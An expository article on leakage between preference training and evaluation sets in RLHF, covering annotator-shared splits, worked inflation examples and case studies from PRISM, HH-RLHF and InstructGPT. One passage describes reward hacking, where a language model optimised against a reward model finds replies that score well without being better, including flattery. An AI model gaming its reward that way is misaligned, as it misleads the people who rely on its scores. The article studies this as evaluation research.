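# Leakage Between Preference Training and Evaluation in Claims of AI Alignment

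## What does a claim that a model is helpful and harmless rest on?

Companies build chatbots by training a language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to give the kind of reply that people prefer. For the preference stage, developers collect preference data, which consists of records in which an annotator (a person or a model) has marked one of two or more replies to a prompt as better. The best-known way to train on these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer then tests the model on material kept out of training and reports that it is helpful and harmless. Helpful means roughly that the model does what users ask and does it well, and harmless means roughly that it does not assist with dangerous requests or produce offensive text.

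The test often draws on the same people, prompts and topics as the training. A model can then score well by learning those people's tastes or the wording of those prompts, and its score will not hold for other people. The extent of this problem depends on how the records were created.

### One preference record

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) published *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, in which the origins of each record are visible. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through a crowdwork site and had them talk to 21 language models.

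A participant who wants to argue about euthanasia first picks a type of conversation (any topic, something tied to personal values, or something controversial where they live) and types an opening prompt. Up to four models reply. The participant rates each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the interface stores the position as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant doesn't see. The highest-rated model continues for the rest of the conversation and gives two replies at each later turn.

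Preference training usually needs only a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, which is cruder information than slider positions. Four rated replies yield up to six such pairs. For other datasets, raters choose between two replies directly, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have reduced even an eight-point scale to a binary label before training. "Chosen" means only that a reply was judged better than the alternative shown, so both replies may be wrong.

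A source is anything that produces several records and makes them alike, and all six pairs come from several. In PRISM, the user who writes the prompt is also the annotator who judges the replies. Elsewhere they may be different people, and Lambert leaves open whether they should be, since someone who has just voiced an opinion may reward a reply that flatters it. The pairs also share a prompt and some fixed wording, since Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer. Wording or formatting that many prompts share around differing content is a prompt template. The pairs share a topic as well. Clustering the opening prompts by meaning gave 22 topics, with 30% of prompts fitting none of them. The models that wrote the replies are also sources, since two replies from one model were more alike in style and content than replies from different models.

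PRISM contains 68,371 rated replies, an average of more than 45 per participant, and unusually, it links each rating to the participant who gave it. Kirk and colleagues list missing annotator identifiers among the gaps in existing datasets, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of training models to individual tastes, still finds few datasets with the features such work requires. Without identifiers, nobody can check later whether the same people rated both the training and test data. Many new projects avoid the expense of human annotators by using a language model to label their data, so every label may come from a single source.

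### From labels to behaviour

A reward model turns labels into scores. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a reply. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted probability that a response is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. For each record, the training procedure computes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and adjusts the model to make that quantity smaller. The quantity is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the largest effect on the model.

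The formula has no term for the annotator. It fits all the labels with one scale of quality, so r also includes any tastes peculiar to the people who did the labelling.

In the classic form of RLHF, the language model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It takes the ratio of π, the probability that the model in training gives a reply, to π_ref, the probability that the starting model gives it, and raises this ratio for the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. β log(π/π_ref) serves as r, where β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to the starting model. A DPO model can therefore rank replies as a reward model does, and researchers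 test it in the same way.

### Training sets, test sets and cross-validation

Developers divide their data to find out whether a model has learned anything general. They train the model on a training set and measure its performance on a test set. They often use a separate development set to choose among versions, because a test set used to guide every step gradually becomes part of the training. When data are scarce, cross-validation lets them use every record for both training and testing. They split the data into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, and average the five scores.

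A random split assigns records to training or test one by one, ignoring where they came from. PRISM has more than 45 rated replies per person, so a random split would put almost every participant in both the training and test sets. A group-disjoint split keeps all the records from one source together, so if records are grouped by participant, all the replies a participant rated go into the same set. Repeating this across folds is called grouped cross-validation. With participants as the groups, a group-disjoint split estimates how well a model predicts the judgements of strangers, while a random split estimates how well it predicts further judgements from people it has already learned from.

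### Four kinds of evidence

Accuracy on held-out preferences is the measure closest to the training data. It is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen reply the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling between 60 and 70% for data such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, because annotators disagree with one another. A score near the ceiling is good evidence that the reward model has learned something about how these annotators choose, but it is no evidence of how a language model trained on those scores will behave. Whether the result also applies to people in general can be judged only from how the data were split into training and test sets. Several newer preference datasets were released without a test set.

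Reward-model benchmarks replace much of the annotators' opinion with checked answers. Each item in RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) has a prompt, a reply that people have verified as better, and a worse one, such as working code and code with a bug. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right answer against three wrong ones in most of the test, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%, and uses mostly unreleased prompts, whereas the older benchmark reused familiar ones. A high score shows that a reward model catches definite errors, which is a reason to try it but weak evidence that it will produce a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that their own benchmark tracks results well for best-of-N sampling,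 in which the language model writes several replies and the reward model picks one. For reinforcement learning, however, the top scorer was not a safe choice, because results could fall sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

Win rates test the language model itself. A judge sees replies from two models to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The judges are members of the public on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website for blind comparisons, and language models in tests such as MT-Bench. Win rates are probably the most direct evidence of helpfulness available, because they cover whole replies to open-ended requests that have no single right answer. But a 60% win rate against a weak opponent means little, and the figure measures what appeals to these judges on these prompts.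 Lambert lists a preference for long replies among the biases that pass from preference data into models. A win rate on everyday requests also provides very little evidence of harmlessness, because comparing two soup recipes, for example, doesn't show how either model handles a request for a poison.

To measure harmlessness, developers send the model dangerous requests and count how many it fulfils, then send innocent requests and count how many it refuses. They need both counts because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues used the same idea to test reward models, with 154 prompts from a test called XSTest that call for a refusal and 250 that contain alarming words but deserve an answer. Lambert recounts that when a user asked how to kill all the Python processes on a server, Claude 2.1 declined to give advice on harming processes.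 He attributes such refusals partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, so a refusal rate describes a model in only one configuration. The results also depend on the list of requests, and a model that rarely fulfils the dangerous requests on the list may often fulfil a kind that nobody thought to include.

According to Lambert, laboratories hold out some evaluations as true tests, but none discloses which, so outsiders cannot tell which scores come from them. Small differences in scores also deserve little weight. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their post-training evaluations, even when they changed nothing in the set-up.

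### Leakage depends on the claim

The standard account of leakage comes from outside language-model research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its prediction target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. The relationship does not exist in the population the scientific claim is about, so the test usually overstates performance. They found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, none of which is the preference training of language models.

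Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The examples beside them here are hypothetical.

| Type of leakage | What it could look like in preference data |
|---|---|
| No test set | A developer reports accuracy on the pairs that trained the reward model |
| Pre-processing on both sets together | A script rescales each annotator's ratings using an average that includes the test ratings |
| Feature selection on both sets together | A researcher keeps whichever features of a reply best predict the labels in the whole dataset |
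| Duplicates | The same prompt and replies appear in training and test |
| Illegitimate features | The text of a reply still includes the name of the model that wrote it, and one model usually wins |
| Temporal leakage | The claim concerns future votes, but some test votes are older than the training votes |
| Non-independence | The claim concerns new people, but the same annotators labelled both sets |
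| Sampling bias in the test set | The tester drops the pairs on which annotators disagreed, which are the hard ones |

Non-independence between training and test data matters most for preference data. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence. In their example, a study claimed to predict gene mutations from tissue images of new patients, but its test used other images from patients already in the training set.

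Whether a split between training and test data is sound depends on the intended use, meaning the people, prompts and situations to which the developer means the score to apply. For example, a firm might train an assistant on preference labels from its 200 employees and test it on further labels from the same 200. Sharing annotators is not a fault if the assistant is only for those employees, since the test matches the use. But if the firm advertises the same score to the public, the score suffers from leakage, even though the data are the same. Leakage in preference evaluation is therefore information that is available in training, would not be available in the intended use, and raises the test score.

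### Repeats, shared sources and exploited rewards

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) withdraws an earlier result that was inflated by overlap between training and test data. Kirin had trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a language model's internal states, to pick the preferred reply in pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. The first version made two rows from every pair, one the exact negative of the other, and split the data by row. The test set therefore contained negatives of training rows, and the probe scored 84.5%. When Kirin kept each pair entirely in either the training set or the test set, the probe scored 61.5%. The first figure came from only 1,000 examples, and both come from one small model family and one dataset, but a gap of 23 points is hard to attribute to chance.

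Group leakage occurs when records from the same source fall on both sides of the split, even if no record is repeated. Another of Kirin's probes judged replies one at a time, and 74% of its test replies had their partner, the other reply to the same conversation, in the training set. The two replies were different texts with opposite labels. The probe learned features of the conversation and tended to give a test reply its partner's label, so it scored 21.75%, far below chance. The corrected figure is 54.9%. Leakage lowered the score here only because partners always have opposite labels. If the shared source were an annotator with consistent preferences, leakage would raise the score.

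Repeated text and shared annotators need different checks. To find repeated text, developers search for matching runs of words; for the open model Tülu 3, they looked for any eight matching words in a row. This search cannot detect an annotator who labelled unrelated prompts in both the training and evaluation data. Kirin's rule is to count the units, such as annotators, that appear on both sides of the split and accept only a count of zero. This count is possible only if the dataset identifies those units.

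A model that exploits errors in its reward has a different kind of fault, which arises in training whether or not anyone tests the model. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will find replies that score well without being better. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer showed up on the other. The held-out reward model exposed the exploitation, but it could only expose errors that the two reward models did not share. Both were trained on data from the same collection, so if its annotators tended to prefer flattery, both would have rewarded flattery and both scores would have kept rising.

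## How can a shared source raise a test score?

Suppose a crowdworker types every prompt in lower case, asks mostly about gardening, and nearly always picks the reply with bullet points. Even if the records omit the worker's name, a reward model trained on some of them can learn to predict a preference for bullet points when a prompt mentions plants and has no capital letters. A random split puts the worker's other records in the test set, where the pattern still holds, so the model predicts those labels correctly. But the model also favours the bulleted reply when a stranger types a lower-case question about roses, although the worker's habit is not good evidence of what the stranger prefers.

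Records from the same source resemble one another. In training, the model learns to associate text features typical of that source with the source's labels. It then applies those associations to test records from the same source, which raises its score.

The source has to leave a trace in the text. Annotators leave a clear one when they write the prompts themselves, as they did for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH-RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Annotators who label other people's prompts are harder to recognise, unless each works through a batch on one topic. If a single judge model labels everything, there is no need to recognise the source, because that judge's habits affect every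 label.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In 60% of pairs, annotators follow a common standard, such as preferring the correct answer, and the model predicts their choice 70% of the time. In the other 40%, each annotator follows a personal habit. Half always choose the longer reply, and half always choose the shorter one. On these pairs, if the annotator appears in the training data, the model identifies them 80% of the time and then predicts their choice correctly. Otherwise, its prediction is right half the time.

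On a random split, nearly every annotator in the test set is also in the training set. The common standard contributes 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 to the score, and the habits contribute 0.40 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.36, for a total of 78%. With new annotators, the common standard still contributes 0.42, but the model can only guess at their habits, which contribute 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, for a total of 62%. The 16-point difference is the inflation gap, which is the score on a random split minus the score on a group-disjoint split with a training set of the same size.

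Now suppose that 80% of annotators prefer the longer reply. When the model can't identify the annotator, its best guess is the longer reply, which is correct 80% of the time. The expected score is 0.42 + 0.40 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 80.4% on the random split and 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 74% on new annotators.

| Annotators' habits | Random split | New annotators | Inflation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
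| 80% share one habit | 80.4% | 74% | 6.4 points |
| All share one habit | 82% | 82% | 0 |

The model recognises annotators equally well in every row, but the gap shrinks as they become more alike. In this example, the gap equals h × q × (1 − m), where h is the share of pairs that habit decides, q is the rate at which the model recognises a known annotator, and m is the share of annotators with the most common habit. The gap is zero if the model can't tell annotators apart or if they all have the same habit.

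A model with a small gap can still predict some annotators' choices poorly. In the second row, the model follows the more common habit. New annotators with the rarer habit always disagree with it on that point, so it predicts only 42% of their choices.

A random split can also lead a developer to choose the model that scores lower with new annotators. A rival model might predict the common standard better, at 75%, but recognise known annotators only 20% of the time. With evenly split habits, it would score 69% on the random split, nine points behind the first model. With new annotators, it would score 65%, three points ahead.

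### When a shared source adds nothing

In *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, Karim and Hossain (2026) tested the two conditions separately. They simulated populations of 400 clusters with 60 people in each, where a cluster represents a group such as a district or school. They then predicted a yes-or-no outcome from eight characteristics. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

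In one version, the clusters had different outcome rates, but a person's cluster could not be inferred from the eight characteristics, and the random split did not inflate the score. In another, people in the same cluster had similar characteristics, but the cluster had no effect on the outcome, and the inflation was negligible. The random split became too optimistic only when clusters differed in outcome rates and their members also had similar characteristics. The excess reached 0.024 in the basic simulation with the strongest clustering, and it was larger for a random forest, the most flexible of the three methods tested.

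Karim and Hossain then compared the two kinds of split on three American health surveys, predicting chronic pain, diabetes and suicidal thoughts. The results never differed by more than 0.004. People in the same cluster were barely alike. The intraclass correlation of a preliminary model's predictions (roughly, the share of their variation that lies between clusters) was only 0.02 to 0.04. Karim and Hossain suggest computing this correlation beforehand and requiring a group-disjoint split if it is about 0.1 or higher.

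So an evaluation that shares its annotators with the training data is not necessarily inflated. But the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to preference data. The survey models had between 14 and 43 predictors, whereas a reward model takes the whole text of a prompt as input, which contains far more clues to who wrote it.

### A formula for the bias

Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, derived a general expression for what sharing adds to a cross-validated score. Code the predicted label ŷ and the true label y as 0 or 1. The error on one record is then ŷ + y − 2ŷy, which is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they don't. If new records are like the old ones except in their sources, the averages of ŷ and y are the same in the test as in the intended use. Only the product term can differ, and so

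inflation in accuracy = 2 × [Cov(ŷ, y) in the test − Cov(ŷ, y) in the intended use].

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when predictions and labels tend to rise and fall together. If both labels are equally common, the covariance in the worked example is 0.14 for the random split and 0.06 for new annotators, and twice the difference is the 16 points found above. The expression holds for any kind of model, but it assumes the inputs come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a change in the prompts, such as a move to new topics.

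When the intended use involves the same sharing as the test, the two covariances are equal and the bias is zero. This happens, for example, with an assistant meant only for the employees who labelled its data. Yuval and Rosset warn against treating every correlation within the data as a fault. If a shared source pushes predictions and labels in opposite directions, the bias is negative and a random split makes the model look worse than it is.

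### How to tell whether a model recognises its sources

A gap between the two splits does not prove recognition, since a model may also do badly on new groups because it trained on too little variety. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) presents a test that separates the two explanations for medical classifiers trained on many recordings per person. These classifiers can learn to identify the person instead of the disease, a fault the paper calls identity confounding.

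Chaibub Neto and colleagues test whether a classifier is recognising people by shuffling the diagnoses among them, so that each person keeps one diagnosis, now often wrong, across all their recordings. They then split the recordings at random, train a classifier and test it, and repeat this for many shuffles. Shuffling breaks any link between the recordings and the disease, so a classifier that had learned only about the disease would do no better than guessing. If the typical score stays well above that level, the classifier must be recognising people. They found strong identity confounding of this kind in data from a Parkinson's study.

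Preference data would need a variant of the label-shuffling test, because an annotator has no single label to shuffle. One could choose half the annotators at random and reverse all their labels. The standard that annotators share would then cancel out, so a model that still scored above 50% on a random split would have to be distinguishing between annotators. The test would show whether the model was recognizing annotators, but not how many points this had added to the original score.

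A simpler check is to train a classifier to guess the annotator from the text. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, lists predictable identifiers as a warning sign of group leakage, along with scores that fall sharply when each subject's records are kept in the same split. Predictable identifiers are weak evidence on their own, because recognisable annotators don't inflate the test score if they all have the same preferences. All of these checks need annotator identifiers.

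### One mistake, two opposite errors

Kirin's study of preference probes trained on HH-RLHF shows both positive and negative leakage. The shared source was the original pair of replies. Kirin used Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter language model that passes text through the same block of layers up to four times, and left its weights unchanged. After each pass, the model has 2,048 numbers for each token, or piece of text. The probes were linear classifiers that multiplied such numbers by weights, added up the results and used the sign of the total to predict a preference.

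The pairwise probe's test set contained mirror images of training rows. The probe's input was the difference between the two replies' numbers, Δ = h(chosen) − h(rejected). A row with Δ was labelled "first is better", and its mirror image, with −Δ, was labelled "second is better". If the probe, with weights w, memorised a training row so that w·Δ was positive, then w·(−Δ) was always negative, which was the right answer for the mirrored test row. Kirin had originally cited this antisymmetry as a safeguard. Memorising was easy, because a probe with 2,048 weights can usually fit 1,000 examples whatever their labels are. The probe scored 84.5%, against 56.5% in Kirin's correction of July 2026, which kept both rows of each pair in the same set, either training or test.

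The pointwise probe judged one reply at a time, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. Partners follow the same conversation, so their numbers were similar, and a probe that had learned to answer "chosen" for one gave the same answer for the other. It scored 21.75% before the correction and 54.2% after. Kirin's later revision, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, puts the two corrected scores at 61.5% and 54.9%.

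In both cases the label flipped between training and test. The pairwise probe's input flipped too, so its answer flipped and was correct, but the pointwise probe's input hardly changed, so its answer stayed the same and was wrong.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the two probes memorised to about the same degree. If the pointwise probe scored 54.2% on the 26% of test replies without a partner in training, those replies account for about 14 of its 21.75 points. The remaining 7.7 points mean that it was right on only a tenth of the replies with a partner in training, so it repeated the partner's label nine times out of ten. If 74% of the pairwise test rows also had their mirror image in training, the same calculation implies that the pairwise probe was right on about 94% of them.

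The false low score did harm because it looked like a discovery. In the paper's first version, from April 2026, Kirin took the 63-point gap between the probes as evidence that the model encodes preference almost entirely as a relation between two replies, and hardly at all as a property of one reply. The July correction cut the gap to 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.3). Comparing two replies still seems to work a little better than judging each one alone, but the claim that a single reply carries no usable signal does not hold.

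Yen (2026) independently made the same mistake in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, which trained probes on a different language model to detect when a passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge. The data came in pairs, one version of each example with a contradiction and one without. The probe at the model's eighth layer scored 24.4% when the rows were split at random and 56% when each pair was kept together. The random split also affected which layer Yen's procedure selected for study. It picked one where the probe did no better than an arbitrary direction in the main controlled comparison.

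Scores far below chance can arise without any near-copies. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging in which a classifier gets every answer wrong. An experiment has four runs, each with conditions A and B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so that order effects cancel out. Suppose the measurements depend only on order, and are 10 for the first condition and 20 for the second. When a run in which A came first is held out, B came first in two of the three remaining runs. The classifier learns that low values mean B, and it misclassifies both measurements in the held-out run. The same happens when each of the other runs is held out, so the score is 0%.

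A two-way classifier that is consistently wrong has learned something, since reversing its answers would correct them. Anyone interpreting such a result as a fact about language models or brains should first check how the data were split between training and testing.

### An error that splitting by pair cannot fix

Kirin's highest figure, 95.2%, came from a larger evaluator, with about 5 million trainable weights, which took both replies together and gave a positive score if it ranked the first higher. Its training and test pairs were properly separate, so shared pairs did not raise the score. The test always presented the chosen reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reversed the order, the evaluator's accuracy fell to 19.5%. An even earlier version had scored 100% by giving every pair a score of about +13, whatever the replies said.

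The remedy is to score each pair in both orders and use f(A, B) − f(B, A), where f is the evaluator's score, so that any constant bonus for coming first cancels out. On this measure the evaluator scored 63.9%. In Kapoor and Narayanan's list, position is an illegitimate feature, because nobody comparing two new replies knows in advance which one to put first. It isn't group leakage, so a perfect group-disjoint split would not have corrected the 95.2% score. Conversely, scoring both orders would not have exposed the leak in the pairwise probe, which was already antisymmetric. Kirin therefore requires both checks.

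### What the corrected score still shares

The pairwise probe's corrected 56.5% is slightly below the results in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which reports that linear probes on several families of language models reach about 58 to 62% on HH-RLHF. The paper attributes this ceiling to the roughly 63% agreement between annotators on that dataset, which would mean that the probes have extracted nearly everything there is to learn.

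That explanation is doubtful. The 63% that Bai and colleagues report is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers, and the preference model agreed with the crowdworkers more often. Kirin puts the accuracy of full reward models on this data at 72 to 75%. A model can evidently predict these crowdworkers' choices better than an outsider who judges the replies on merit. The crowdworkers may share tastes that the researchers lack, or the model may have learned the habits of particular people.

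The second possibility is a serious concern for this dataset. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. A typical conversation supplied about four comparisons, which were all made by the same person and shared much of their text. Kirin's July correction split 40,000 pairs into 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing and confirmed that no pair was in both sets, but that check doesn't cover conversations or annotators. Because so few people produced most of the labels, splitting by pair almost certainly puts the busiest annotators in both sets, so even the corrected score mostly measures how well the probe predicts people whose other choices were in its training data.

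## Do preference models predict people they have not learned from?

The direct way to find out is to train a model on some annotators, test it on others, and compare the result with a random split of the same size. Researchers who study language understanding made this comparison before preference training was common. They found large drops in performance on one dataset and mixed results on others.

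### Annotators who write the questions

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on three datasets that contain no preference labels. For MNLI, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to predict which. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions. A few people wrote most of the questions, and one worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

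Geva and colleagues first added the annotator's identifier to every example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Telling a model who wrote a question therefore helps it answer, at least on two of the datasets.

They then removed the identifiers and trained BERT to tell from the text who wrote each example, choosing among the five most productive annotators and "other". They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions to that annotator that are correct. A perfect score is 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the main CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.8 on the most productive OpenBookQA annotator, but below 0.5 on the main MNLI annotators.

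The last experiment held out annotators from training. In some runs the test set came from one prolific annotator, and in others from five people who had each written little. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Annotators | Five minor annotators held out | One prolific annotator held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −13.5 to +8.2 |
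| CommonsenseQA | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −3.8 to +7.7 |
| MNLI | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 | −3.0 to +4.6 |

The 23-point fall was measured on only about 44 questions, and repeated runs varied by around 8 points. But the fall was at least 12 points for all five groups of minor OpenBookQA annotators, which is hard to attribute to chance.

A model may score low on a new annotator because it doesn't know the annotator's habits or because the annotator writes hard questions. Geva and colleagues used an augmentation test to distinguish these explanations. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out annotator's examples into the training set, removed other examples to keep its size constant, and tested on the annotator's remaining examples. Accuracy should jump if the problem was unfamiliarity with the annotator, but change little if the questions are hard.

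Once the model had trained on examples from the prolific annotators, its score rose by 10 to 20 points for all of them on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. On MNLI the score hardly moved, so the low scores there came mostly from hard examples. On CommonsenseQA, the model had scored 4 and 8 points above the random split on the two busiest annotators before it had seen any of their work. These two wrote easy questions, which hid how much the model lost by not having learned from them. Anyone who looked only at those scores would have wrongly concluded that new annotators were no problem.

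The augmentation test can't separate the effect of a worker's habits from the effect of their topics. If one worker wrote all the questions about volcanoes, a model trained on a tenth of them would learn about volcanoes as well as about the worker. The test also needs a fair number of examples from each held-out person, which many preference datasets don't have.

### Annotators who only judge

Geva's annotators wrote the text that the model had to classify. A model can learn much less about annotators from text they only labelled. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used datasets in which people judged existing texts, for example for offensiveness, emotion or humour. On four of the five datasets with more than 50 annotators, a BERT model given only the text was as accurate on new annotators as on known ones, to within 0.2 points. On the fifth, a sentiment dataset,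 accuracy fell from 47.1% on known annotators to 43.9% on new ones, though part of that fall may come from a smaller training set.

The result changed when Deng and colleagues gave the model information about each annotator, in the form of learned numbers representing the person and their labelling tendencies. Accuracy on the sentiment data rose to 64.6% for known annotators, but for new ones it was 37.9%, six percentage points lower than with the model that ignored annotators.

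These are classification labels, not choices between replies. Preference data usually fall between the two cases. In PRISM and HH-RLHF, annotators write the prompts but not the replies, so the text holds some clues to the annotator, but fewer than if the annotator had written both.

### InstructGPT's labelers

In 2022, OpenAI tested reward models on annotators they had not learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but about 40 contractors ranked the replies. Because the customers and contractors were different people, the models' predictions needed to be checked separately for each group.

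Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID and split the data by ID, so no user's prompts were in both the training and test sets. The split did not separate the labelers, who supplied the training rankings and also carried out the main evaluations.

The labelers were split into five groups, and reward models were trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, in rotation, with three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of new labelers 69.6% of the time (±0.9) and those of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time (±0.4). It is unclear from the description whether the comparisons behind the 72.4% were also in the training data. If some were, the 2.8-point gap partly reflects memorization of those pairs, and the drop in accuracy from switching to new people is less than 2.8 points.

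OpenAI also asked contractors who had produced no training data to compare the finished models. Like the training labelers, they strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the models were not simply overfitting to the training labelers' preferences, which seems right for labelers of this kind.

The gap was probably small because the three quantities that set it in the worked example (the influence of habit, the recognition of known annotators and the variety among them) were all low here. Labelers had written only a minority of the prompts, so the text contained little that the reward model could use to identify them. They also went through the same training, followed detailed written instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, all of which left less to personal taste.

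OpenAI had also selected the training labelers with a screening test, but this doesn't appear to have made them unusually alike. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the separate contractors, who took no such test.

But a new labeler is a contractor from the same suppliers doing the same job. The 69.6% accuracy is a good estimate of how well the reward model would predict another such labeler's preferences. It is much weaker evidence about customers' preferences, because customers never read the labeling instructions and they know what they meant by their own prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler may misjudge what the user wanted.

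### How few people label the data

About 20 crowdworkers produced most of the HH-RLHF data, fewer than the forty labelers on OpenAI's team, and they had more freedom. Bai and colleagues chose which of the busiest workers to keep by the quality of their writing rather than by their agreement with anyone else, and largely let them use their own idea of what was helpful or harmful. The workers' personal habits therefore probably affected the data more than those of OpenAI's labelers did.

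The standard split put 95% of the data in the training set and 5% in the test set. The main part of the dataset has about 140,000 comparisons. If those 20 people produced 80% of it, they supplied an average of about 5,600 each, and a random 5% test set would contain about 280 from each.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare HH-RLHF with PRISM and with their own dataset, Community Alignment, which they report covers five countries.

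| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Median comparisons per annotator | Records linked to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | Yes |

A large gap seems most likely in HH-RLHF, but outsiders can't test for one because the public release lacks annotator identifiers. PRISM and Community Alignment allow the test, but they have far more annotators, each with far fewer comparisons, so a reward model has less opportunity to learn any one person's habits.

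### What a reward model remembers

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used both of those datasets to find out which preference pairs a reward model gets right only because it has trained on them. Their measure is counterfactual memorization. For each pair,

memorization = E[p(chosen preferred) | pair in training] − E[p(chosen preferred) | pair not in training],

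where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice, and E is an average over many trained copies of the model. Suppose the copies that trained on a pair give the right answer a probability of 0.95 on average. If the other copies give it 0.90, the model has learned a general rule that covers the pair, and memorization is only 0.05. If the other copies give it 0.40, memorization is 0.55, and the model knows the answer only from having seen it.

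The measure takes a lot of compute because the model must be trained many times. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a reward model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out about a fifth of the users each time, so that every pair was in 20 of the training sets and absent from 5. They left out all of a user's records together to prevent group leakage. The datasets were PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, and the English-language part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 users.

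The models tended to get most pairs right whether or not they had trained on them, so those pairs needed no memorizing. To explain the rest, Verhoeven and colleagues described every reply by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added what the datasets record about users and models. They then trained a small network to predict how much each pair was memorized and calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

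In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 language models had written the replies. The reward model was not given their names, so it must have detected their styles. It favoured the models that users generally favoured, and it memorized the exceptions, in which a user had rejected a popular model's reply. It did much worse on exceptions it had not trained on.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this a shortcut. That may be a little harsh, because some of the 21 models were better than others, and a style that goes with good answers is useful evidence. But a split by user leaves all 21 models on both sides, so even when everyone in the test set is new, a preference model can score better by knowing these models' styles. That knowledge would help little once other models write the replies.

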